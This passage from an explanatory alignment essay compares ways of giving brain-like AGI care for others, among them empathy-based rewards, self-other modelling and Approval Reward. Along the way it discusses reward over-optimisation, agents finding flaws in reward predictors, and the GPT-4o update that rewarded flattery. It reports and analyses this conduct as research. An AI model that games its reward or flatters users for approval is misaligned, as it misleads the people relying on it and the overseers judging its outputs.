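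This method avoids the objection to empathy by default, because the designers included the other agent's imagined welfare in the value the robot is supposed to learn. Further training will therefore maintain the robot's concern for the gardener. According to Carauleanu and colleagues, however, the method is hard to scale up because it depends on hand-coded mechanisms. In a simple grid, a programmer can represent "being the other one" by swapping the positions of two agents, but there is no equally simple operation for imagining Rita's reaction to a letter.

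Another limitation is that the agent judges the other's welfare by its own needs. A robot that doesn't eat would see nothing wrong with an empty refrigerator, and would learn to leave a hungry person without food. Self-Other Modeling, a related method published by Roberta Raileanu and colleagues in 2018, uses an agent's own policy to infer others' goals, and also assumes that the agents have similar rewards. Byrnes's circuit has a version of this problem, as in the case of the agent that has never felt spite.

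### What carries over to brain-like agents

The reason for over-optimisation doesn't depend on language. Any agent that searches hard for plans that score well on a flawed predictor will tend to find its flaws, and a brain-like AGI would probably search harder than the models that Gao and colleagues trained. Their curve is less likely to carry over, because it measures distance from a language model that could already write competent answers before reward training. A brain-like agent would have no such starting point, and its predictors would keep learning while it acted. The GPT-4o update also gives a reason to distrust any signal that rewards approval regardless of its cause, though it can't show how readily an agent that had not learned from human writing would discover flattery.

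*Features as Rewards* relies more heavily on how developers train language models. Gemma had learned much about which statements tend to be true before the researchers trained any probes, and they could keep a copy of it from then. The designers of a brain-like AGI could also save a copy of its world model and use it to compute rewards. But an early copy would lack the concepts the agent learned later, while a recent copy would include any mistakes it had made in the meantime.

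The language-model tests of self-other overlap also depend on text, where a researcher can replace "you" with "Bob" and leave the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. An unlabelled world model doesn't allow such a simple swap. The experiments on simulated agents are closer to Byrnes's proposal because those agents learn from reward. But the agents are tiny systems with few concepts, and their designers specified in advance what counts as "self" and "other".

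In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes expects future AIs to be ruthless and uses Approval Reward to explain why humans aren't always ruthless. Reward models and user feedback can't test that explanation because they score only what a model produces, not what it thinks. Testing it would require comparing an agent that gets a reward for the thought of someone's approval, including when nobody is watching, with an otherwise identical agent that gets a reward only when a person expresses approval.
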